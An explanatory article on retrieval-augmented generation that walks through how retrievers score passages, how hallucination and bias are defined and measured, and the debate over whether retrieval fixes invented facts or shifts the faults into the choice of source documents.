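# Retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucination and bias, and the risks of choosing its sources

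## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what hallucination and bias mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system answers a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a large language model, which writes the answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce plausible text. Without retrieval, it can use only what it learned in training, which is limited to what the training data cover and is unreliable on obscure subjects.

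*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Facebook, University College London and New York University, gave the technique its name. Legal research tools, company help desks and web answer engines such as Perplexity now use it. Vendors promote it as a remedy for hallucination, roughly the invention of facts, and less often for biased answers. Critics reply that it moves the faults into the source documents and gives power to whoever chooses them. Others say it works if people choose and rank the documents carefully. Much of the disagreement is about technical details, and some of it arises because people use "hallucination" and "bias" to mean different things.

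### From a document to an answer

In an invented example, a customer types "How long do I have to send back a faulty kettle?" into a shop's help page. The system can search a corpus of three short documents: the 2026 returns policy, the 2019 returns policy, which nobody took down, and a care guide.

Before any question arrives, the system splits each document into passages, because the one sentence that matters would be hard to pick out of a whole manual. It then builds an index for finding passages quickly. Lewis and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The shop's documents are short enough that each makes one passage.

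The part of the system that scores passages against the question is the retriever. The older way to score is by shared words, and the standard formula for it is BM25, for which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, are the usual reference. As *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) writes it, with the letters changed to match those used below, the score of a passage $z$ for a question $x$ is

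$$\text{BM25}(x,z)=\sum_{t\in x}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,z)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,z)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|z|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the question. $f(t,z)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is high for rare words and near zero for words like "a". $|z|$ is the passage's length and avgdl is the average length in the corpus, which are used to keep long passages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ sets how strongly length affects it.

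The newer way is by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, produced by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system computes one for every passage in advance and one for the question when it comes in. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

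where $\mathbf{q}$ is the question's embedding and $\mathbf{d}$ the passage's. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Two will do for the shop, and if the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the made-up scores come out like this:

| Passage | Text | Words shared with the question | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
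| Policy of 2019 | Customers can send back faulty appliances within 14 days. | send, back, faulty | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Policy of 2026 | Buyers may return defective appliances within 30 days of delivery. | none | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Care guide | Descale your kettle once every month. | kettle | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 |

These embeddings all have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the 2019 policy, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

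A word search limited to two passages picks the 2019 policy and the care guide. It misses the current policy because the customer didn't use the words "return" and "defective". The embedding search finds both policies. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives a real example in which someone asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and the useful passage has the word "villain". Word matching is still useful, especially for names and other exact terms, and many systems run both searches and merge the results.

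Neither score has anything to do with truth or date. In the example the obsolete policy comes first under both.

The system keeps the top $k$ passages, often five or ten; for the shop, $k$ is 2. Many systems then rerank them with a slower model that processes the question and passage together, or with a rule that ranks recent or official documents higher. The system puts the remaining passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and instructions, such as to use only these passages and to cite them. The language model, called the generator in this role, then writes the answer with citations. The citations are also generated text, and they can point to the wrong passage.

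### The formula of 2020

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one probability. In the version they call RAG-Sequence,

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ a retrieved passage. $p_\eta(z\mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives to the passage for this question. This weight grows with the exponential of the inner product of the two embeddings, which equals their cosine when the embeddings have length 1. $p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that the generator produces $y$ given the question and that passage, calculated as a product of probabilities, one for each successive piece of a word. $\eta$ and $\theta$ are the trained parameters of the retriever and the generator. The two sides are approximately equal because the sum covers only the top $k$ of millions of passages.

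For the shop, the scores 0.96 and 0.80 turn into weights of 0.54 for the 2019 policy and 0.46 for the 2026 policy. Suppose that the generator repeats the number in front of it with probability 0.9 and gives the other policy's number with probability 0.05. Then

- "14 days" gets 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.05 ≈ 0.51
- "30 days" gets 0.54 × 0.05 + 0.46 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44

and the customer probably hears the wrong number. Now delete the 2019 page. The care guide moves up into the top two, and the weights become 0.55 for the 2026 policy and 0.45 for the guide. Even if the guide leaves the generator guessing, with a probability of 0.2 for either number, "30 days" rises to about 0.59 and "14 days" falls to about 0.12. Nobody has touched the retriever or the generator. One decision about one document reversed the answer.

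Lewis and colleagues also tried a variant, RAG-Token, in which each successive piece of the answer can draw on a different passage. Most systems built since then skip the explicit sum. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, describes the basic design, in which the system appends the search results to the generator's input. The generator reads all the passages at once, and there is no visible measure of how much each one contributed to the answer. Their order can matter, and the report mentions studies in which models did better when irrelevant documents came first.

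### Closed collections, the open web and agents

The corpus can be closed. Ask Practical Law AI, a product of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, searches only the company's own practice guides, which the company advertises as more than 90,000 resources written and curated by over 650 attorney editors. Somebody has read and approved everything such a system can find, but it can find nothing else, and it inherits its editors' mistakes and omissions along with their expertise.

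It can also be the open web, as with Perplexity or Microsoft's Bing Chat, where a search engine finds pages and the language model uses them to write a text with references instead of the traditional list of links. The web covers a vast range of topics and is up to date, but no one has vetted its pages for this purpose. Combinations are common. For example, a company may let its assistant search internal files first, then the web.

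Both kinds of corpus can also serve an agent, a system in which the language model issues searches, reads the results and searches again. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. The system keeps a working memory that at first holds only the user's question. At each step, the model uses that memory to decide whether to run a search with a query it writes, reason, use another tool, or stop. The system adds any result to the memory, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a step limit. The model then writes the answer.

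Unlike a system that searches only once, an agent at the shop could notice the two conflicting periods, search for "current returns policy" and find out which one applies. But its later queries depend on what the earlier ones found, so a misleading first page may misdirect the rest of the search. Mishra and colleagues list the compounding of early errors among the design's risks.

### False statements and ungrounded ones

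A hallucination, in the broadest usage, is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Using one term for both faults causes problems, because a statement can be grounded and still be false. A statement is grounded if the source given to the model, or cited in the answer, supports it, but that source may be wrong.

Real systems produce statements that are grounded but false. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, describes an answer from Lexis+ AI that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer linked to a real case that describes the standard, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Old documents are enough to cause such errors. When Lewis and colleagues gave their system a Wikipedia index from 2016 and asked for the world leaders of 2018, it got 4% right.

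An answer can also be true but ungrounded. If a system is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and answers "yes" without a source, it is correct, but the answer is ungrounded. The generator may have learned the fact during training. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the passages it retrieved contained the answer.

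Researchers have drawn the boundary of hallucination in different places:

- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mean plausible falsehoods. They note a common alternative, under which a hallucination is any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt.
- Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set two tests side by side. Under the faithfulness test, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual test, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is untrue.
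- Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect, or if it is "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source which does not support it. A correct answer without citations is merely incomplete in their scheme.

The kettle example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the keyword search retrieved the 2019 policy and the care guide, and the correct period is 30 days.

| Answer | Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Unfaithful to the passages (Valjakka and colleagues) | Incorrect or misgrounded (Magesh and colleagues) |
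|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days", citing the 2019 policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| "30 days", citing nothing | No | Yes | No |
| "30 days", citing the care guide | No, the period is right | Yes | Yes |
| "60 days", citing nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last answer is one that everyone would call a hallucination. A vendor could report perfect faithfulness for a tool that always gave answers like the first, even though every answer would be wrong.

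Measured hallucination rates depend on the test used. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had seven language models label the same answers. For most combinations of labelling model and answering model, agreement with the people improved when the instructions asked about factual correctness rather than faithfulness. When asked about faithfulness, the models had marked true additions as hallucinations. The questions were ordinary quiz-style ones, and the researchers accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG. Companies use the word "hallucination" even more loosely. Magesh and colleagues found one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to use it only for made-up cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that could be true even if the linked cases were irrelevant, as long as they were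 real.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to clear this up by asking every study to state what it treats as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher testing summaries would count that answer as an error, while one testing general knowledge would count it as correct. In their worked example for RAG, the retrieved documents are assumed to be correct and take precedence over the model's memory. This rule is sensible for testing whether a generator reads properly, but the test can't detect errors in the corpus, which are what critics of retrieval worry about.

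### Social bias, political slant and coverage bias

Lewis and colleagues warned in 2020 that any outside source "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias". The term "bias" covers at least three things that need to be measured separately.

Social bias is a systematic tendency to answer by stereotypes about groups such as women, older people or the members of a religion. For example, a recruitment assistant might repeatedly doubt that older applicants can use a computer. Political slant is a systematic lean towards one side of a political dispute, as when a system asked about rent control regularly gives the landlords' case at length and the tenants' case in one line. Coverage bias is the over- or under-representation of people, places, languages or views in a corpus. Hagen and colleagues raise this concern about Wikipedia, which conversational systems have relied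 on so heavily that they reproduce its gaps.

Coverage bias describes documents, whereas social bias and political slant describe answers. A fault in the documents does not always reach the answer. A corpus with hardly any pages in Quechua may never produce a stereotype about Quechua speakers, but it will serve them poorly when they ask questions. An archive split evenly between left-wing and right-wing newspapers can still be full of clichés about women. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), places the sources of unfairness in both retrieval and generation, so even a flawless corpus would not remove the language model's own biases.

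The rent-control answer could be slanted even if every sentence and citation in it were accurate, because of what the retriever left out. A method that reduces false statements may therefore do nothing to reduce bias.

### Where someone makes a choice

Curation means deciding which documents enter a corpus, which stay out, and how the system ranks or labels them. In a running system those decisions are scattered over the whole pipeline, and some of them look like mere engineering:

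- Admission: which documents go in, and when they come out again. The shop went wrong here, by leaving the 2019 policy up.
- Cutting: how long a passage is and where it ends. If the heading "Policy of 2019, no longer valid" lands in one passage and the rule in the next, the rule loses its date.
- Indexing: whether the system matches words, embeddings or both, and which embedding model it uses. A model trained mostly on English may place texts in other languages badly.
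- Ranking: how many passages survive, and whether recency, authority or variety counts alongside similarity.
- Labelling: whether a passage reaches the generator with its date, author and legal status attached, or as bare text.
- Instructions to the generator: whether it may add things from memory, what it should do when passages disagree, and whether it may abstain, that is, decline to answer because the evidence is too thin.

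At the shop, one employee could make all six choices, but on the open web different parties make them. Publishers decide what to put online and how to divide it into pages, a search company indexes and ranks those pages, and the chatbot's maker writes the instructions. The person asking has little part in any of this. Hagen and colleagues write that in most current systems the provider governs the index and users have minimal control, if any, over what goes into it.

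## The case that retrieval is the remedy

People who promote retrieval see all these points of choice as a strength, because a language model working from memory offers hardly any. What it learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, so no one can correct what it learned about faulty kettles by editing a line of text. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers cannot easily add to a model's memory or revise it, that they get little insight into why it gave a particular answer, and that the model may hallucinate. But a corpus of ordinary text is "human-readable" and "human-writable", so people can check what the system draws on and edit it. One use they suggested was to give the system a medical index and let people ask it medical questions.

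### Replacing and citing documents

Lewis and colleagues tested the "writable" part by listing 82 political posts, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the outdated 2016 copy, it scored 4% on the leaders of 2018.

| Index | Correct on the leaders of 2016 | Correct on the leaders of 2018 |
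|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia of December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia of December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index was enough to bring the system up to date, with no change to the retriever or the generator. A model that answers from memory would have needed more training. The system still got about three in ten answers wrong with the right index, so having the current document in the corpus did not guarantee a current answer.

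A system that retrieves documents can also cite them. If the shop's assistant cites the 2019 policy for its "14 days", the customer can open the page and notice the date. If the assistant answered from memory without a citation, the customer would have no source to check.

### Rare, recent and private facts

A model's memory is best for facts that its training data repeat many times. Plenty of web pages mention both Paris and France, but perhaps only two or three mention a minor poet together with the village where the poet grew up. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) took questions from several quiz-style collections and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and the paper found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper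 estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to compete on questions with little support in the training data. Growth of just three orders of magnitude would take one model in the study from 176 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to 176 trillion. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the number of such documents.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same pattern by sorting the subjects of questions into popular, middling and obscure. GPT-4 and Llama 2, a model from Meta, became less accurate as the subjects became more obscure. Even on the most popular subjects, GPT-4 got only 46% right and Llama 2 got 19%. Questions about academic subjects were especially hard, and the models got only 16% and 13% right, respectively, on the best-known ones.

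Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, give an example of what can happen when a model has learned little about a subject. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. It wrongly described Cho as a former Go champion. The answer also included real conference names and technical terms, which made the false parts more believable.

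If a model's memory is good enough for famous subjects but poor for obscure ones, a system might retrieve only when it needs to. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) studied systems that decide question by question whether to retrieve. It used a test called PopQA, which turns facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions and records how popular each subject is.

These models are old, and newer ones remember far more. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that scaling has improved average performance, but models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

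The argument is stronger still for recent and private facts, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model. Even a model that had memorised all its training data would lack a returns policy that a shop changed this morning or never published, so someone has to give it the document.

### The first measurements

Lewis and colleagues compared their system with T5, a Google model that answered from memory. The version of T5 they used had 11 billion parameters, while the generator in their own system had 400 million. An answer counted only if it matched an expected one exactly. These are the best scores on three sets of questions:

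| Test | T5, from memory | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.6% | 44.5% |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia version) | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| WebQuestions | 44.7% | 45.5% |

A small model with access to Wikipedia beat a much larger one without it, though only barely on WebQuestions. Retrieval itself probably accounts for more of the gain than the new design does, since an earlier system that retrieved passages and copied the answer out of them had already reached 41.5% on Natural Questions.

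A system can get more answers right without making fewer false statements, so Lewis and colleagues also tested its writing. They gave the system an answer, such as "Washington", and had it write a clue for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. BART, the same generator without retrieval, wrote that the state has the largest number of counties in the US, which is false. With retrieval, it wrote that Washington is the only state named after a president. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues for factuality, which they judged by whether trusted outside sources could confirm each clue. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. In another 17.7%, they judged both poor.

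Shuster and colleagues, also at Facebook, tested retrieval in conversation, where the system has to work out what to look up. They used chats on topics that were not in the models' training for the task. Raters judged 100 responses from each model. They marked a response as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas, and as knowledgeable if it contained some correct information, so one response could be both.

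| System | Passages | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

FiD-RAG processes each passage separately along with the conversation, then lets the generator draw on all of them at once as it writes.

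Results like the fall from 68.2% to 7.9% built retrieval's reputation. In one chat about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART's reply gave his birth year as 1931 and placed him in England's youth teams. A system with retrieval correctly gave his birth year as 1977 and his nationality as French. By 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues could state as background in *The Other Side of the Coin* that RAG "effectively reduces the generation of factually incorrect content", before raising doubts about its fairness.

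The size of the effect is uncertain, because the raters were researchers from the same laboratory and a sample of 100 leaves room for several points of error either way. BART was also a weak model that made things up most of the time, so it had a lot of room for improvement. FiD-RAG's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it was given 25 passages instead of five, and Shuster and colleagues warned that "simply throwing lots of documents into a model" can do harm. Even in the best early evidence for retrieval, the benefit depended on which documents reached the generator and how many.

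### Current models with and without search

Search has since brought models close to a perfect score on short factual questions. SimpleQA is a set of questions that each have one short, undisputed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview reached 90% on it and that GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model, reached 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are thought to contain errors, so the highest realistic score is about 97%. Fan and colleagues think the test can measure little further improvement in systems that can search. They built a harder test, on which the best system with search still hallucinated in about 30% of its claims.

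Without search, some of the strongest models still guess often when they do not have the answer. Evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the questions come from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software, and are meant to be so difficult that only an expert would know the answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. The models get no documents and no tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm then calculates

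$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partially correct}+\text{declined}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are false.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On this version, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. For three of these models, the published scores are enough to work out how many of all the questions they got wrong:

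| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Carbon did not get 42% of the questions fully right, and 11% of that 42% is just under 5% of all questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from its overall score of 48, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It got more questions right than either Gemini model but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

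Models' own memory has improved. When the test appeared in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, from Grok 4 and GPT-5. The comparison with 2026 is inexact because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since revised the questions, but removing those that had become too easy can hardly explain the rise.

Defenders of retrieval take the high rates as evidence that a model often lacks the answer and gives no sign of it. The two Gemini models complicate this argument because they decline most of the questions they can't answer. Developers can evidently reduce false statements without giving the model any documents.

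Changing how models are scored may be part of the remedy. An ordinary test counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the view that this kind of scoring perpetuates hallucination. The overall AA-Omniscience score also penalizes wrong answers, so a guess with probability $q$ of being right adds $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, which is positive only if $q$ is above one half.

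A customer who is told "I don't know" still has no date for returning a faulty kettle. Retrieval can supply the date, and in practice admitting ignorance and retrieval work together. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that recognise the limits of their memory are well suited to using tools, because they can tell when to look something up. They add that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For instance, if it doesn't recognise an acronym in the question, it may search for the wrong thing.

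### Using retrieval against bias

The argument about bias rests on the same advantages. A developer can add or remove documents in a slanted corpus the same day, whereas changing a slant the model learned in training means retraining it, which may change other answers too. Retrieval can also give the generator several viewpoints. Suppose a system asked about rent control keeps the four highest-scoring passages, and all four come from landlords' associations, with tenants' groups just behind. A rule that no side may fill more than two places would bring the tenants' case into the prompt without changing the language model.

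For social bias, the hope is that evidence about a person will displace a stereotype about a group. In a hypothetical example, a recruiter asks an assistant which of two applicants, aged 61 and 27, will need more training on the company's scheduling software. If the assistant at first has only their ages, it should say that age doesn't settle the question. But a model that has learned from many jokes about older people and computers might in effect assign a probability of 0.7 to the older applicant and 0.3 to the younger.

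Then the retriever finds both CVs. The older applicant ran this same software for four years, and the younger has never used it. Suppose that such a pair of CVs is 20 times as likely if the younger applicant is the one who needs the training. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the chance that it is the older one becomes

$$\frac{0.7\times 1}{0.7\times 1+0.3\times 20}=\frac{0.7}{6.7}\approx 0.10$$

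A language model doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation shows that the argument needs documents that bear on the question. If the CVs never mention software, they are equally likely in either case, so the 20 becomes a 1 and the answer stays at 0.7. The answer still rests on the stereotype, and the assistant ought to abstain. BBQ, a test of stereotyping that Ni and colleagues describe in their survey, includes both questions with enough context to settle the answer and questions without it.

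The company could also remove dates of birth from the CVs before indexing them. The assistant would then have one fewer cue for the stereotype, again without any retraining.

The first experiments with using retrieval to reduce bias in text have had mixed results at best. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieval often made models with fewer than 8 billion parameters less fair. The clearest attempt to use retrieval against bias comes from image generation. A program that turns descriptions into pictures may respond to "a photo of a doctor" with one white man after another, because its training pictures were like that. FairRAG, a system by Shrestha and colleagues (2024), supplements the description with reference pictures of people from a wide range of demographic groups. According to Ni and colleagues, this makes the results more balanced and representative. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) also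 credits the method with increasing demographic diversity in pictures of people, and treats it as an exception in a field that had paid little attention to fairness. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) says FairRAG demonstrates that outside knowledge can be a "debiasing resource when carefully designed".

But success is easier with pictures than with text, because "a photo of a doctor" has no single correct answer and the system should produce variety. The recruiter's question concerns two particular people, and varied documents about older workers in general would not show which of the two has used the software. FairRAG also needs a collection that already contains people from many groups, and someone has to decide which groups to count and in what proportions to show them.

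## The case that retrieval moves the faults to the sources

FairRAG depends on the people who choose the pictures in its collection, and critics make the same objection to retrieval in general. A system that answers from documents can only be as good as the documents, the search that finds them and the decisions about what to include. Critics rarely deny that retrieval reduces invented facts, but they argue that it adds steps that can fail, does not remove the incentives that lead models to guess, hides the choice among sources, and makes the remaining errors more convincing by putting citations next to them.

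### A chain of four steps

For retrieval to produce a correct answer, the corpus must contain a document that addresses the question, the retriever must find it, the document must be right, and the generator must read it correctly. The last condition can fail even when the others hold. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), by Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington, gives an example from October 2021. A University of Utah page listed things to avoid when someone has had a seizure, under the words "Do not". Google's summary included the list but left out those words.

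Suppose that each step works nine times in ten, provided the earlier ones have worked. These numbers are invented, but they show how small failures add up. The chance that all four steps work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, and 10,000 questions turn out like this:

| What happens | Questions |
|---|---|
| No document addresses the question | 1,000 |
| A document exists, but the retriever misses it | 900 |
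| The retriever finds a document, but it is wrong | 810 |
| The generator misreads a correct document | 729 |
| All four steps work | 6,561 |

In the first two rows, 1,900 questions in all, the generator has no useful passage. It can abstain or fall back on its memory. If it repeats the error whenever the document is wrong, the totals are:

| Without a useful passage, the generator | Right | Wrong | Declined |
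|---|---|---|---|
| abstains | 6,561 | 1,539 | 1,900 |
| uses a memory that is right half the time | 7,511 | 2,489 | 0 |
| uses a memory that is right one time in ten | 6,751 | 3,249 | 0 |

Retrieval can also lower the accuracy of a model that already answers well from memory. If $m$ is the share of questions that the model gets right from memory alone, the system with retrieval and fallback gets $0.6561+0.19m$ right, which is an improvement only if $m$ is below 0.81. On famous subjects, where memory might be right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 83%. On a shop's private returns policy, where memory is useless, accuracy would rise from about zero to 66%. The chain argument is therefore weakest for the rare, recent and private facts that defenders of retrieval care about most.

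Irrelevant passages can distract a model, so the calculation favors retrieval by assuming that a failed search does not affect how well the model answers from memory. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system that searches only once cannot request missing information partway through an answer, and may hallucinate instead. Models also often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input. Search and memory failures probably coincide often, too, since an obscure subject tends to have few documents and the model tends to remember it badly.

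Defenders reply that answering from memory also takes several steps. Someone must have written the fact down correctly, training must have absorbed it, and the model must recall it when asked. Nobody can inspect those steps separately, but an engineer can check which passages the retriever found and see where the process failed. An agent can also search again. If a second search had an independent 90% chance of finding what the first one missed, the search step would work 99% of the time, and overall success would rise from 66% to 72%. In practice the searches are not independent, because both may miss a document with unusual wording. Searching again also doesn't correct a document that is wrong.

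### The incentive to guess

In the second table, the system with the worst memory gets 190 more questions right than the one that abstains, so a developer who counts only right answers would choose it, even though it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove a general version of this point. Ordinary tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so an answer with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average. Even a wild guess scores more on average than abstaining, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could rank below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

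The proof doesn't depend on where a model gets its information. Kalai and colleagues accept that studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval, but note that this kind of scoring "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". Some mistakes also have little to do with missing documents. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

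A failed search can be hard for the generator to detect, because a basic retriever returns its top $k$ passages however poor they are. When the shop deleted its 2019 policy, the retriever returned the care guide in its place. The generator's prompt is full of text about kettles whether or not any of it gives the return period.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns on average

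$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. With a target of 0.5 it costs one point, as in the overall AA-Omniscience score. At that price, the abstaining system in the example would score 5,022 and the one with the worst memory only 3,502.

Defenders see this as a complaint about tests. A model without retrieval is also rewarded for guessing, and it has to guess more often because it lacks the answer more often. Another result in the same paper supports them. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a model fresh from its initial training should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model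 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system that looks birthdays up doesn't have to remember them. Both sides can be right, since retrieval reduces how often a model needs to guess, but the scoring still rewards guessing when the model lacks the answer.

### One answer from many sources

Shah and Bender (2022) raised the objection about hidden choices in *Situating Search*, a response to proposals from Google to answer questions through a conversational system built on a language model. Their example is a person who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list of results lets the person see and compare who is offering help. A single synthesized answer may mix several of these sources, and the person never learns what the options were.

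In another of their examples, someone in the US asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not knowing that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. Thousands of pages say that "you" can call at any time. In a list of results, the names of the hospitals and insurers are a clue that the choice matters. An answer with only one phone number leaves out that clue, even if the number is real and the page it came from is accurate.

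No corpus is neutral in this view, because people wrote the documents, and other people decided what to collect and how to rank it. Small differences in a query's wording can change which source the system uses. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* reports that in January 2021 Google highlighted different answers to "when did people come to america" and "when did humans come to america". The answer to the first implied that only white Europeans counted as people. Someone who typed only one question would have had no reason to suspect that the other gave a different answer.

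Shah and Bender accept that traditional search has biases. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography. But they argue that a reader with a list of results can ask where they come from, what else the search engine holds, and what it has left out. They also doubt that showing both sides is enough. A system that gives two viewpoints without saying how widely people hold each, or what kind of source supports it, may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. This is a problem for the rule suggested for the rent-control question, that neither landlords nor tenants may fill more than two of the four places. Equal space may suit a dispute about values, but it would mislead readers where nearly all the evidence supports one side.

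Single answers are now common in search. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries through Google in each of seven countries. An AI-written answer appeared for 42% of queries in the United States. Across all seven countries, one appeared for about half of health queries and 5% of shopping queries.

Shah and Bender's 2022 paper dealt with systems that might be only loosely connected to their sources. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they consider retrieval-augmented generation directly. They concede that it offers potential ways to trace where information came from, and that showing the sources "somewhat" reduces the risk of misleading people. But they expect an appealing summary to discourage people from opening those sources, and they call for studies of how often people open them.

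Researchers remain divided. Before the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Hagen and colleagues asked participants whether RAG would replace ranked search for ordinary users; 16 said no and 13 said yes. One working group wanted to reverse the design into "generation-augmented retrieval", in which the language model would help people find and engage with sources. Another concluded that RAG is better than a ranked list for combining information from many places, but warned that people who regularly leave this work to it may lose the ability to do it themselves.

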